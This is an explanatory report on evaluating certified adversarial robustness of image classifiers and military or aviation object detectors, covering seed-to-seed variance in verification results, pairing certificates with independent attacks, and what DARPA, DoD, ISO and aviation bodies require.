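Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can differ greatly in how many images a verifier can certify. Le and Cao trained ten small classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to recognise frost in images of the Martian surface. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights and other random choices in training. They stopped training each network once it reached a fixed accuracy, then ran a leading verifier on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes for each.

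The table shows results for some of the l-infinity perturbation sizes they tested. The standard deviation measures the spread between the ten networks.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Mean certified share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
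| | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The best and worst MNIST networks differed by as much as 83 points. Accuracy did not reveal these differences, since it varied by only 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 on Mars frost. Le and Cao also reviewed 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. None reported a confidence interval, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

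The MNIST result is striking partly because it comes from testing where the certified share falls fastest. Between perturbation sizes 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001. A spread of 29 points could therefore come from networks that differ by only about 0.001, or 14%, in the perturbation they tolerate. Readers can see this if the supplier reports the certified share at several perturbation sizes.

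The evidence from Mars frost is weaker. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a spread of up to 5 points between equally robust networks, and the spread was only 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six sizes tested. The comparison with the 11 papers is also imperfect because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while methods like *LipNeXt* build networks specifically for certification, and these may vary less. All 20 networks were small classifiers for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and how much detectors vary is unknown.

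Le and Cao object to training many networks and delivering the one with the best certified share. Each proof about the chosen network would still be valid, but the network's score would probably overstate its performance on new images. When they split their 100 images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on Mars frost. A supplier can avoid the bias by choosing the network on one set of images and reporting results on another. If the supplier later retrains the detector, for example to use it in a new theatre, the old certificates no longer apply and the certified share may change considerably. A buyer who expects regular retraining should ask for results from several seeds.

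### Reporting an attack alongside the certificate

A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case performance, and an attack gives an upper bound. In the rewritten claim above, the proof covers 372 of the 400 images, the tester found failures in 20, and the remaining eight are undecided. The number of images on which the detector withstands every brightness change in the set is therefore between 372 and 380, or 93% to 95%.

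If a second supplier's detector also survives attack on 380 images but has certificates for only 240, its true worst case could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. A better attack might lower the upper figure, and a tighter proof might raise the lower one. Without either, the buyer can't tell whether the detector is fragile or the proof is loose. *Detection as Regression* left a very wide gap of this kind, with a certified recall of at most 16% and an attack that barely reduced recall.

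The certificate and the attack result must refer to the same property, perturbation set, model and images. For a smoothed detector, the attack has to target the smoothed model. If an attack succeeds on an image certified against every perturbation in the set, the cause may be a bug in the verifier or a difference between the certified and delivered networks. With smoothing, it could also be an unlucky sample, though this is very rare. Attacking certified images is therefore an easy way to check the supplier's work.

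The supplier has little reason to look for a strong attack, since a weak one makes the detector look better. DARPA warns in its call for proposals that one of its candidate measures, the accuracy lost under attack despite a defence, can be gamed with a weak attack. A team independent of the supplier should therefore carry out the attack, with full access to the model.

### What defence and aviation bodies ask for

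GARD helped to fund median smoothing, since *Detection as Regression* lists it among the grants that supported four of its six researchers. The 2019 call asked theorists for defences with performance bounds that depend on the threat and the available resources. However, DARPA's main scores came from attacks. One was

(M − P)/(N − P),

where N is the accuracy without an attack, P is the accuracy under attack without a defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the defence. If these are 80%, 20% and 65%, the score is 0.75. The goal for still images in the final phase was more than 0.95. M and P depend on which published attacks the evaluators use, so even a perfect score is no guarantee against a new one. The evaluations included object detection, but DARPA did not require certificates. It treated GARD as basic research and excluded military datasets.

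A later programme, SABER, is further from certification. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced it as a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team is to test autonomous ground and air vehicles in repeated field exercises. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the red team will assess vulnerabilities and share its findings with the defenders, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope.

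The US Department of Defense now has test policy documents specifically for AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) provides procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and a second department guidebook (2025) does the same for autonomous systems. According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, manuals set out what is required and guidebooks explain how to do it. A general duty to supply certificates would therefore belong in a manual. A supplier who claims that the manual requires or accepts a certificate should be able to cite the paragraph that says so.

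ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Of these documents, it is the most relevant to bound propagation. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. Because it is a guide to method, a contract that cites it would still have to specify the property, perturbations and images.

In civil aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, and an industry group has been drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP 6983. In 2024, Belcaid and colleagues expected the standard's first public version in the second quarter of 2025. Their account of the two documents focuses on defining operating conditions, checking that the data represent them, and tracing the delivered software back to the trained model. They followed part of this process without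 producing a robustness proof.

GARD and SABER clearly did not require certificates for detectors. The evidence that the other documents don't require them is weaker, because it comes from their stated purpose and how engineers have applied them. A buyer should therefore check the current texts before telling a supplier that no such requirement exists.

### Two meanings of "certified"

In aviation, certification usually means that an authority has approved a product after examining evidence about its design, testing and development. A product can have this approval without a robustness certificate, and vice versa.

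*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* uses "certified" in the aviation sense. Belcaid and colleagues list the conditions in which the drone detector must work, such as time of day, landscape type and drone size. They require a classification accuracy of at least 90% for nearby drones and 80% for distant ones, fewer than 20% false alarms, and an answer within 50 milliseconds. None of these requirements limits what an attacker can do. The researchers describe their process as only partly compliant with the draft standard, so the title does not mean an authority has approved the system.

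*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) extends DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, to a YOLOv8 detector that identifies military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. "Low criticality" means the detector is not directly involved in flight-critical operations. Its output can still influence tactical decisions, so a buyer shouldn't read the label as a judgement about how much harm a wrong target could cause.

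### Are narrow proofs worth buying?

Sceptics doubt that such proofs have much to do with performance in the field. DARPA pointed out in its 2019 call that a defence built for changes of one mathematical kind leaves the system open to others. On its *GARD* page, DARPA adds that researchers often evaluate robustness with simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that in military testing generally, technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. On this view, a buyer learns more from a red team that attacks the whole vehicle outdoors than from a proof about one network's input.

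The opposing argument is that a red team can report only the attacks it tried. DARPA's call describes an arms race in which new attacks keep defeating defences, whereas a proof rules out every successful attack within the perturbations it covers. Noémie Cohen and colleagues regard stability under plausible disturbances as a minimal requirement for confidence in a landing system. Their analysis also showed that their toy detector had weak guarantees at long range, which an average score over all distances could have hidden.

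The two kinds of evidence address different questions, and the case for a proof depends largely on how much computer time and accuracy it takes. Verifying an unmodified detector against changes in lighting takes computer time before delivery and leaves its normal accuracy intact. Median smoothing reduced YOLOv3's AP on clean images by about a third. That loss is certain in every mission, but according to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks it protects against in operational settings. Verification is easy to justify if lighting matters to the mission. Smoothing would need evidence that an enemy can alter the digital image and that the certified radius is large enough to stop them.
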